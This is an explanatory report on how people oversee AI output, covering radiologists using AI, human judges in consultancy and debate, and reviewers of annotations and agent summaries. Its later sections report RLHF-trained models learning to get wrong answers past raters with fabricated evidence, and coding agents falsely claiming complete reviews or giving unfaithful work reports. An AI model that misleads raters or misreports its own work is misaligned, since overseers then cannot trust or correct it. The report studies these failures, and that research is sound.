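A hypothetical radiologist gives a patient a 30% chance of disease after seeing the X-ray and uses a weight of one half.

| What the AI reacted to | Factor at face value | Correct factor | Correct probability | Radiologist's probability with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sign the radiologist had missed | 16 | 16 | 87% | 63% |
| The shadow the radiologist had already considered | 4 | 1.2 | 34% | 46% |

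A cautious radiologist adjusts in the right direction but not far enough when the AI has new evidence, and adjusts too far when it repeats old evidence. In the second case, the radiologist's estimate rises from 30% to 46%, which is further from the correct 34% than the original estimate was. If the radiologist treats anyone with at least a 40% chance of disease, the AI has turned a correct decision not to treat into a wrong decision to treat, even though the radiologist gave its evidence only half weight.

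Agarwal and colleagues show that automation neglect alone could not make AI assistance harmful, since a radiologist who used only some of the new information would still do better than one who used none. The harm occurs only if radiologists fail to allow for the evidence they share with the AI. The readers in Alberdi's study may have made a similar mistake with unmarked cancers. A faint lesion can make a weak impression on the reader and also go unmarked by the software, so a reader who treats the missing mark as independent evidence against cancer counts the faintness twice.

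Radiologists can therefore give the AI too little weight on average and still miss its errors. The average includes some cases where they should have moved much further toward the AI's assessment and others where they should hardly have moved at all. Even a small shift can change a decision if the radiologist was already close to the threshold, and many decisions about difficult cancers are that close. The face-matching students who gave the computer's labels only about a quarter of the ideal weight were misled in the same way.

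In one experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI. Their performance improved overall with AI, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) also reports an automation bias rate of 7%, meaning that wrong AI advice overturned an initially correct judgment. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it increased the influence of the AI's estimate and seemed to make the errors worse.

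Agarwal's results differ from those of the mammography studies partly because the researchers used different cases. Alberdi and Taib selected cases in which the computer had failed, whereas Agarwal averaged over cases in which it was right and cases in which it was wrong. The outputs also differed. A radiologist who sees "30% chance of disease" can judge how much attention it deserves, but one who sees an unmarked mammogram can't tell how close the software came to marking something.

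Agarwal's estimates have limits. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared each diagnosis with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. If those five made the same error as the AI, the study would not have counted it. The researchers also leave open whether the participating radiologists combined the evidence badly or misunderstood how the AI worked. Training might correct a misunderstanding more easily, for example by showing radiologists which kinds of finding the AI detects from signs that people tend to miss.

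Unless radiologists learn to combine the information better, Agarwal and colleagues recommend using the AI's prediction to assign most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist working without it, and few to a radiologist who sees the prediction. This would avoid the harm that AI predictions do to radiologists' judgment, but no person would review the cases that the AI decided alone. If the AI were confidently wrong about one of those cases, a reviewer could find the mistake only by checking a sample afterwards.

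## Human judges of language-model answers

Someone who rates a chatbot's answer about contract law may have no opinion about the question until they read the answer, whereas a radiologist can form an opinion of a mammogram without the computer. In that case the rater can't set the answer aside, because it is both the label and the thing they have to judge.

Researchers have studied three arrangements that treat the label differently. In consultancy, an adviser model argues for one answer, which the experimenters choose so that it is right half the time. In open consultancy, the model chooses the answer itself. In debate, each answer has its own advocate.

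| Arrangement | Who picks the side | What the label is worth | Accuracy of a judge who always accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | The experimenters, at random | Nothing | 50% |
| Open consultancy | The model | As much as the model's accuracy | The model's accuracy |
| Debate | Nobody, as both sides have an advocate | There is no single label, unless the judge knows or guesses which side the model favours | – |

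Consultancy gives researchers as many wrong answers as right ones, but it also guarantees that judges who simply defer to the adviser score badly. Outside the laboratory, people mostly face something closer to open consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares consultancy to the everyday decision to accept or reject one model's answer. It also notes that in an earlier experiment with human advisers, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An adviser can therefore affect what a judge looks at as well as what the judge concludes.

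### Questioning a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues used open consultancy to study judges who know that the model is usually right. In their first study, 192 online participants each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability for each option, asked GPT-3.5 about the question, and then gave their probabilities again. The researchers had chosen the questions so that GPT-3.5, when asked directly, got exactly three of each person's four right, but they told participants only that it was right most of the time.

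Participants began at 55% correct, little better than guessing, and finished at 71%. They would have scored 75% by accepting all of the model's original answers. Their final answers were correct about 82% of the time when the model's original answer was right, and in 72 of 192 cases (about 38%) when it was wrong.

Even 38% is too high an estimate of how often participants caught an error. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations and found that in 20, GPT-3.5 had changed its answer and argued for the correct one, so these participants had not needed to resist it. Another 12 involved slips, outside help, prior knowledge or no useful information. In the remaining 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer by probing it in different ways, which means that questioning exposed the error in roughly one case in five.

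If we treat disagreement with the model's original answer as an objection, the two accuracy rates give a sensitivity (d′) of 0.60 and a threshold (c) of 0.62. If there are three right answers for every wrong one and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best threshold at that sensitivity is ln(3)/d′, or about 1.8. A judge using that threshold would object to 6% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones, and would be correct 75.3% of the time, compared with 75% for a judge who accepted every answer.

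By this standard, the participants objected too often given how poorly they could tell right answers from wrong ones. Telling them to defer more would have raised their accuracy but left almost no oversight. To reach 80%, they would have needed a d′ of about 1.25, twice what they had.

#### Arguments for both answers

Before questioning GPT-3.5, half of the participants also read two arguments it had written, one for each option. They finished at 73% correct and the other half at 69%, but the two groups' gains in accuracy did not differ significantly. The arguments did weaken the model's influence. On average, participants who read them multiplied the odds they gave the model's original answer by about 3, compared with about 5 for the others.

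Participants who had read both arguments were also more accurate when the model was wrong. They may have become better at spotting errors, or just warier of the model. They shifted their probabilities less towards the model's answer whether it was right or wrong, which suggests general wariness. But wariness alone should also have made them less accurate when the model was right, and Recchia and colleagues found no such drop. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and each participant saw only one question that the model had got wrong, so the benefit needs to be replicated.

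An earlier study with weak AI models as judges found that judges who saw both sides did better when the overseen model was wrong but worse when it was right.

### Twenty minutes of research

People who can only question the model have no independent source to check it against. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues let 106 freelancers search the web for about 20 minutes per question, but not use other AI systems. Each freelancer answered 48 questions over several weeks. They gave a probability before seeing GPT-4's answer and reasoning, another after reading them, and a third after their research. GPT-4 was again right on three-quarters of the questions. Half of the freelancers also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

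The group with this guidance finished at 73% correct and the group without it at 74%. The freelancers did no better than someone who accepted every answer. They spent about 1,700 hours on research, assuming everyone used the suggested time.

The guidance didn't help on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong. Both groups moved equally far towards its wrong answers, but the guided group moved less towards its right ones. Experts who examined the guidance for the twelve wrong answers thought only about 40% of the research questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

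In one example, the freelancers had to choose between two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", which differed in a single word. GPT-4's third suggestion, to check the translation of "At the funeral, I", was sensible but useless for choosing between them, because both options began with the same words for that phrase. A freelancer who confirmed that part could still come away feeling that the answer had passed a test.

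Recchia and colleagues think something like this happened widely. After doing their own research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers than before, even when those answers were wrong. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias and suggest that participants grew more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and a search will support most of them.

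Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 may get questions wrong when easily found web pages point to the wrong option, which would make even an unbiased person more confident in that option after researching it. A comparison with people who researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answer would help separate the two explanations. Ten people did this and averaged 73%, but they were too few to settle the matter and were not assigned at random.

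Those ten researchers' scores varied widely. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Recchia and colleagues trained GPT-4o on records of the two best researchers' searches, but it did no better than when they simply asked it the questions.

Bonuses for correct answers may have helped a little. In the first wave of 67 freelancers, the guided group did slightly but significantly worse than the other. The researchers then offered the remaining 39 freelancers a bonus of $15 for most correct answers and relaxed the instructions about how to spend the time, and the difference disappeared. But these freelancers also became more confident in wrong answers after their research.

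### What people know that the model does not

In an earlier experiment with more hopeful results, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people talking to a language model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. The questions came from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension. The result seemed to show that ordinary people could get good answers from an unreliable model by questioning it closely.

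Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the MMLU conversations and found that participants who finished with the right answer had sent fewer messages, an average of 4.5 compared with 5.6 for those who finished with the wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. The pattern fits this strategy but does not prove it, because harder questions would also produce longer conversations and more errors. In the QuALITY conversations, length made no difference.

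If people did use this strategy, its benefit is easy to calculate. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions, and the model is right on a share m of those. Answering them personally and deferring on the rest beats the model alone by

gain = k × (1 − m)

A person who knows 30% of the answers gains 9 percentage points if the model gets 70% of those questions right, but only 0.6 points if it gets 98% right. The gain shrinks as models get better at questions people can already answer, and it requires no skill at judging an argument.

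On many tasks, there is already little to gain from adding human judgment to the AI's. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, and that simply combining their judgments added 0.4 points to the AI's accuracy.

### Evidence without a verdict

Help from an AI usually includes a conclusion, an explanation, a level of confidence and some evidence. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a study at Google DeepMind, separated these elements. Raters judged whether sentences from Gemini, Google's chatbot, were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker had already split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and given a verdict.

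On all 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and unaided raters 75.1%. The main comparison therefore used the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident and got only 60.5% right. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of the fact-checker's output or none of it.

The table gives the results for three of the groups. For d′ and c, a rating counts as an objection if it differs from the fact-checker's verdict, whether or not the rater saw that verdict. The 45% is also calculated, from the group's overall accuracy and its accuracy when the verdict was right.

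| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | 1.18 | 0.23 |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% | 0.95 | 0.60 |

Raters who saw only the evidence became better at telling when the AI was right. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict mainly made raters less willing to disagree with it. Their accuracy rose about 15 points when the verdict was right and fell about 16 when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy hardly changed.

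Jain and colleagues warned raters in several places that the fact-checker could be wrong, but the warnings did not prevent this. One group also saw the fact-checker's confidence, which for these sentences was never above 62%, and still did significantly worse than unaided raters when the verdict was wrong. Raters who saw only the verdict, without reasoning or a confidence level, did not do significantly worse. But the result was close to the threshold for significance, so it does not show that showing only a verdict is harmless.

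Another group saw two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts, much like a debate with one turn each. The outputs neither misled nor helped this group, whose overall accuracy was 64.9%. Jain and colleagues suspect that many participants ignored the material, which was twice as long as anything the other groups saw. The researchers had also not trained the fact-checker to argue both sides.

Showing raters only the evidence helped partly because this AI was better at finding evidence than at drawing conclusions from it. It quoted web pages word for word, and the quotations could be accurate and useful even when it drew the wrong verdict from them. Showing only the evidence would protect raters less if a system chose quotations to support a conclusion, because its verdict would then determine what they saw.

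The benefit also disappeared as raters gained experience, so testing the tool only on new raters would have overestimated its value. In a later round with the same pool of people, unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and the full output with verdict and confidence made raters significantly less accurate overall.

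### Why training on approval is worse than random error

This report has so far considered whether people notice the mistakes of a model that stays the same. Developers also use people's ratings to change the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and training adjusts the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings. The first model can then learn to exploit any mistake that raters make consistently.

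Let a be the share of the model's answers that are right, h the chance that a rater approves a right answer and f the chance that a rater approves a wrong one. Then

approval rate = a × h + (1 − a) × f

If raters make random slips, pressing the wrong button 20% of the time, h is 80% and f is 20% whatever the answers look like. The model can then raise its approval only by raising a, which means being right more often. The slips average out over many ratings.

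If confident prose or impressive quotations sway raters, the model can raise f instead. If half its answers are right and it learns a style that raises f from 20% to 65%, approval rises from 50% to 72.5% with no gain in accuracy. The incentive to be right also weakens, because each extra percentage point of accuracy now adds 0.15 points (h − f) to the approval rate, down from 0.6.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that someone has to check the citations to tell a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced, and that developers skip this laborious step when they collect preferences. A rater who rewards answers for looking sourced, without opening the links, rewards real and fake citations alike.

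For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues used RLHF to train small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then compared human ratings of the models' output before and after this training. In all three experiments, approval rose while correctness barely changed.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
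|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the reading task, raters used the full three minutes for both versions of the model, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's output. Lack of effort therefore does not explain their errors. Three minutes was far too short to read the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words), so raters had to rely heavily on the model's own argument and quotations. After RLHF, the model's fabricated evidence was more convincing and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent.

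In the programming task, the trained model wrote less readable code with fewer of the obvious mistakes raters looked for. Raters resorted to running their own tests. One of the model's faulty programs passed every test a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's faulty program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but often failed the rater's first test.

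#### A problem with the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code behind these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, they report that the software cut the reading passages so short during training that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. In terms of the formula, the model therefore had almost no way to raise a. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could not have recognised a right answer anyway, and persuasion was left as the main way to get a higher score.

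In a repeat of the experiment that used general chatbot preferences, with the full passages restored and a newer model, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. With the new model but the passages cut again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it did not fall as the reward rose. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from restoring the passages.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human ratings, so they have not shown that people would spot the corrected model's wrong answers more easily. They also did not correct the other two experiments, though they found that the software had cut off roughly a third of the programming problems. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that Wen's experiment shows how strong that incentive is under normal conditions.

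The experiment is still good evidence that a model can learn to get wrong answers past human raters without anyone intending it, but it doesn't establish how often that happens when the model could get the same approval by being right. Scalable oversight is meant for the hardest questions, where developers often can't give a model that option because neither the model nor the raters can reliably find the answer.

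### Debates with human judges

Debate is supposed to give judges an opposing debater with a reason to expose fabricated evidence, which Wen's raters lacked. In earlier experiments, debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, but short debates over a text did not help.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared debate with consultancy on factual claims about COVID-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics, and ran 448 sessions of each method with GPT-4o. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Most of debate's advantage came from people with mainstream views. Sceptics improved under both methods, and their improvement did not differ significantly between the two.

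The overall figure for consultancy combines two large, opposite effects, which can be calculated from Rahman's detailed results. The table shows them alongside the results of Recchia's first study.

| | When the model argued for, or first gave, the right answer | When it was the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman, before consultancy | 62% | 61% |
| Rahman, after consultancy | 84% | 37% |
| Recchia, after questioning the model | 82% | 38% |

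The two studies used different models, subjects and people, so the close match is partly luck. But in both, judges with a single adviser did well when it was right and badly when it was wrong. In Rahman's sessions, they abandoned their first answer about 60% of the time when the consultant argued against it. They showed some judgment, switching in 75% of cases where the consultant was right and 51% where it was wrong.

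Debate's lead over consultancy depends on the consultant being wrong half the time. If the consultant is right in a share r of cases and the rates in the table stay the same, judges' accuracy is about 37% + r × 47 points, which reaches debate's 70.1% when r is about 70%. With a consultant that was right three times in four, judges would have been slightly more accurate overall than with debate, but they would still have accepted most of the wrong answers. This is a rough estimate, because the rates might change if judges knew how reliable the consultant was.

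Open consultancy with a model that is usually right is therefore harder for a new method to beat. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which a scalable oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and 507 human judges across five experiments. The debates were about little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life, and about half of the judges began with a false general belief about the subject. Each judge saw only one session. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy.

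The improvement with debate is statistically significant, but judges still finished only about eight points above guessing. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 judges for debate and 80 for consultancy. With groups of that size, the nine-point difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance. The debate group also started ten points lower, which left it more room to improve.

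Pooling judges' votes and weighting them by confidence raised groups' accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but discussion after the debate did not make individual judges more accurate. Judges who were highly confident after a debate were right about three-quarters of the time, so a developer could rely on those judgments and send the others for further checks. However, only 28% of judgments met the strictest confidence level.

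The same kind of debate helped AI judges less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that might be due to chance. Developers who replace human judges with cheaper models therefore can't assume that debate will improve the models' judgments.

The approval formula would apply to debaters trained on the judges' verdicts, but none of these human experiments trained them that way. A debater that gains from winning can also learn to raise f, although its opponent gains from lowering it again. According to Carro and colleagues, researchers in 2026 produced the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, compared with standard training on AI feedback. Another team found that debate training improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught debaters to exploit the judge.

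### Older models, paid raters and two-way questions

Most of these experiments used models much weaker than current ones, so the results probably overstate how well judges would do now. The 40 participants who caught GPT-3.5's errors by questioning it did so mostly because it contradicted itself. Recchia and colleagues warn that this method would fail against a model that was wrong but consistent, or one that hid its errors well. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games in which debate did best, but every method's success rate fell as the overseen system grew stronger. Newer models also make fewer errors on questions of a given difficulty, so a judge may see a long run of right answers before each wrong one.

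The judges were mostly online workers with little reason to care about the answer. One of Recchia's freelancers passed the task to somebody else. Specialists would have more knowledge to check the label against, and Jain's raters improved with practice. But even after Jain and colleagues offered to double raters' hourly pay for scoring at least 80%, those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did significantly worse than unaided raters when the verdict was wrong.

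Nearly all the questions had two possible answers, which makes judging easier in one respect, because a judge who correctly rejects the model's answer knows the right one, and two arguments cover every possibility. But a long report or a large program can be wrong in hundreds of places, and a judge who suspects a fault still has to find it. An opponent in a debate could point to the faulty line, but a second argument for a different conclusion might not mention it.

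## Pre-filled labels in annotation and summaries of what agents did

Many people who review AI output start from a machine-generated description. Annotators correct labels that a model has filled in, and developers use the corrected labels to train or test models. Programmers give a task to an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps by itself, and then read the agent's own account of its work. Annotators can usually see the evidence beside the label, while programmers often have to look for evidence of what the agent did.

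### Correcting values that an AI has already entered

Correcting a model's labels, known as pre-annotation, can be cheaper than labelling everything by hand. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested what affects how well people do this. They recruited 2,784 online workers in the United States and showed each one ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Beside each table was a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", which the worker marked as correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the values themselves. The first three were all correct for some workers and all incorrect for others. The results come from the remaining seven, four of which were incorrect.

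Half of the workers only had to mark a wrong value as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right one. Workers who had to type made fewer corrections. They accepted more wrong values and rejected fewer right ones, as one would expect if the extra effort had raised their threshold for rejecting a value. They were more accurate overall (68% versus 66%), but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics and the time they took.

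One unusual table may have contributed to the higher accuracy. Its value was right, but only 21% of workers accepted it, because they had to know two ways of accounting for emissions from electricity to see that it was right. Anything that made people less willing to object would have improved their results on that table, even if it didn't make them better at checking.

A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered questions about their attitudes to AI. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong values and were less accurate, and attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Sceptics objected more often, including to values that were right. Objecting often helped in this task because four in seven values were wrong, but it could reduce accuracy in a batch where the model was nearly always right. It is therefore unclear whether the sceptics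 were better at telling right values from wrong ones.

Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference, and neither did varying whether the AI's first three values were right or wrong. Manzey's students were more careful after they had seen their aid fail, but people can only learn from a failure they notice, and Beck's workers missed many errors. They caught 82% of values with wrong digits and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the task's definitions. The last figure may be low because these errors were hard to spot. No group worked without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many errors the AI's values caused.

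### When a model's suggestions shape its own answer key

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) did include groups without suggestions. Its 410 online annotators did a more subjective task. In the main experiment, they read 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and decided which of 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, applied to each. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some annotators saw themes suggested by GPT-4, either as a list or already highlighted among the options.

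The majority of annotators chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had assigned when they worked without its suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they saw them. If the majority kept all the themes it would have chosen anyway, it also accepted roughly 70% to 80% of the rest. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent this increase.

GPT-4's suggestions saved no time. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators with suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the others.

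Schroeder and colleagues then used the majority's choices as an answer key to score GPT-4. Their measure, F1, combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds, and a perfect score is 1. GPT-4's labels were the same both times, but it scored 0.47 against the key made without suggestions and 0.79 against the key made with them. The score of another model, Llama, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the key was made with Llama's own suggestions.

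A simple invented example shows how this happens and why it matters. Suppose that a batch of items has two possible labels. Model A is right on 70% of the items and model B on 80%. Annotators working alone are right on 90%, and everyone's errors are independent. The score of model A against the annotators' key is the share of items on which both are right plus the share on which both are wrong:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%

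Now the annotators see model A's labels. On half of the items they accept the label without checking, and on the other half they judge as before. Model A automatically agrees with the key on the first half, so its score becomes

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 66% = 83%

| | Key made without suggestions | Key made with model A's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the key that is right | 90% | 80% |
| Measured accuracy of model A (really 70%) | 66% | 83% |
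| Measured accuracy of model B (really 80%) | 74% | 68% |

The key has become worse, yet model A's score has risen by 17 points and it now appears much better than model B. A developer who relied on this key would choose the wrong model. If the developer also trained a new model on the key, the new model would learn some of model A's mistakes and would lose points wherever it avoided them.

The example assumes that the annotators were better than the model, which is harder to establish for subjective themes. The theme "basing decisions on data" applied to 4 excerpts in the key made without suggestions and 19 in a key made with them. GPT-4 may have used a broader definition of the theme, or annotators working alone may have overlooked some of these excerpts. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), an annotation project in which a model and people both inferred speakers' characteristics from text, reports that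 the model found several examples annotators had missed at first.

*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) offers clearer evidence that suggestions can make an answer key worse. It examined the common practice of having people correct the output of a parser, a program that analyses sentence structure. The corrected annotations were of lower quality than those people made without the parser, and they made the parser seem more accurate than it was. But even if suggestions improve a key, a model's score against a key it helped write is not an independent test.

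Agreement between annotators, which researchers often take as a sign that labels are reliable, does not reveal the problem either, because people who follow the same suggestion will also agree with one another. In the New York experiment, the five annotators unanimously chose only 8% of GPT-4's themes when they worked without suggestions, and 38% when the themes were already highlighted.

### What a summary leaves out of view

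A summary of an agent's work differs from a label because it also selects the evidence the reviewer sees. A label can discourage someone from looking at the evidence, but the table that contradicts a wrong emissions value is still on the annotator's screen, and a lesion that software has left unmarked is still visible on the mammogram. If an agent was supposed to read 40 files and skipped three, its summary may not mention them. To notice the omission, the reviewer has to open the log of the agent's actions or know from another source what the summary should have included.

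Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' final messages with their logs in 5,851 sessions from real software projects and found that the messages referred to about one action in eleven. A language model given only the final message could reconstruct about a fifth of the log, measured by types of action. Neither figure depended on whether the developer later had to correct the work, so a brief report did not indicate that the work was faulty.

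Suppose that a summary mentions a share m of the agent's actions, and that the reviewer examines all of those and also looks up a share g of the rest. The share of actions examined is then

m + (1 − m) × g

If m is one in eleven and g is 10%, the reviewer examines 18% of the actions. They could then catch at most 18% of the faults, if faults were spread evenly across the actions and visible only there. In practice the limit is less strict, because many actions are harmless and a test of the finished program can expose a fault wherever it arose. A good summary has to leave out most routine steps. The figure of one in eleven is also somewhat too low, because Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched each claim to at most one action, so a sentence that covered ten edits counted as covering only one. They also tried to measure false claims, but drew no conclusions because their automated judge disagreed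 with a human coder on 44 of 99 claims.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) checked for misleading summaries more directly in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave 12 models tasks that required reading a set of files, such as deciding whether a payments service was ready for release, and checked the logs to see which files the agents had read. A file counted as read if the agent had read even one line of it. Agents left at least one file unread in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 80% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap.

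In all, 409 runs ended with a false claim of a complete review, while only 366 covered every file. Even if all 366 of those reports also claimed a complete review, 53% of all such claims would have been false. Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed defects the researchers had planted about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file. A user who checked each problem listed in the report would not have found the missed defects.

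A summary can also mislead when every action in it is real. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tested whether a plugin would start, using a stand-in for the program the plugin normally connects to. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the plugin hung on the user's next attempt. Checking that the test had been run would not have revealed the error, which was in what the agent concluded from it.

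However, *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions of their pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program, generally matched the edits. A reviewer can check a description against the edits, much as an annotator checks a value against a table. But the edits don't show which files the agent never read or which tests it never ran.

### Checking an agent step by step

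*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of whether giving reviewers the whole sequence of steps solves the problem, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code. It displays its plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions and screenshots.

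In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and could intervene. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. In another task, one of these two participants ordered a pizza, garlic puffs and fries, and believed the log, which listed all three items as added to the basket although it contained only two.

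Some participants missed errors even though they had seen a reason for doubt. One participant noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, but decided to trust it anyway. More often, participants found the display too long and repetitive to follow, especially when they returned to a task after doing something else.

The researchers then tried three shorter displays of finished tasks. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written explanation linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Reviews with the list took the longest. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between displays. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart may encourage that mistake because a sensible plan looks the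 same whether or not the agent carried out each step correctly.

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list with the full sequence of steps, so that clicking a requirement led to the relevant text and screenshot. Each participant judged four answers with this redesign and four with the original display, and half the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the published averages.

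| | Original display | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (out of 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People found errors faster with the redesign, but they didn't find more. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because nobody rejected a correct answer.

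Confidence also became less informative. With the original display, people who accepted a wrong answer were on average noticeably less sure than those who accepted a right one, so a supervisor could have sent the doubtful cases for another check. With the redesign, the two groups were about equally confident. Each display had only 11 wrongly accepted answers, so the size of the change is uncertain.

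The green ticks that the redesign added beside requirements reported as complete may have contributed. The researchers added them by hand but followed the agent's account, so they also ticked requirements that the agent had wrongly reported as complete. Participants could also search the web during the study, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. They might not make that effort at work.

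Participants also wanted to know what the agent had not done, such as which sources it had ignored. One said they could check particular facts but not whether the search was complete. A more detailed account of the agent's steps does not show this, because it includes only the steps the agent took.

### What developers choose to check

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 professional developers in mid-2025, 12 of whom worked at the researchers' own company. The developers seldom watched their agents work. Most oversight took place before the agent started, when developers set limits and agreed on a plan, or after it had finished. Reviewing unfamiliar code was slow, and each correction could change other parts of the program, which developers then had to review again.

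The developers used several shortcuts. Some judged the work by the agent's plan, assuming the agent had followed it. The log analysis by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggests that this is risky. Agents' reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the work itself, but they became more like the plan as the work departed from it. A developer who compares the report with the plan may therefore be falsely reassured in the sessions where the agent did not follow it.

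Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. This is a better check, because tests run the program rather than rely on the agent's account of it, but its value depends on who wrote the tests and what they cover. In Wen's experiment, a faulty program passed every test one rater wrote. One interviewed developer argued that people could stop reading the code altogether if they took full responsibility for the tests.

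Developers also skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything odd, which works best for errors that leave a visible trace. They tended to trust the agent when they did not know the programming language or library, even though they were least able to notice mistakes then. One developer gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, but models can make the same mistake. In the New York annotation experiment, Llama's themes matched GPT-4's more closely than either model's themes matched the unassisted annotators'.

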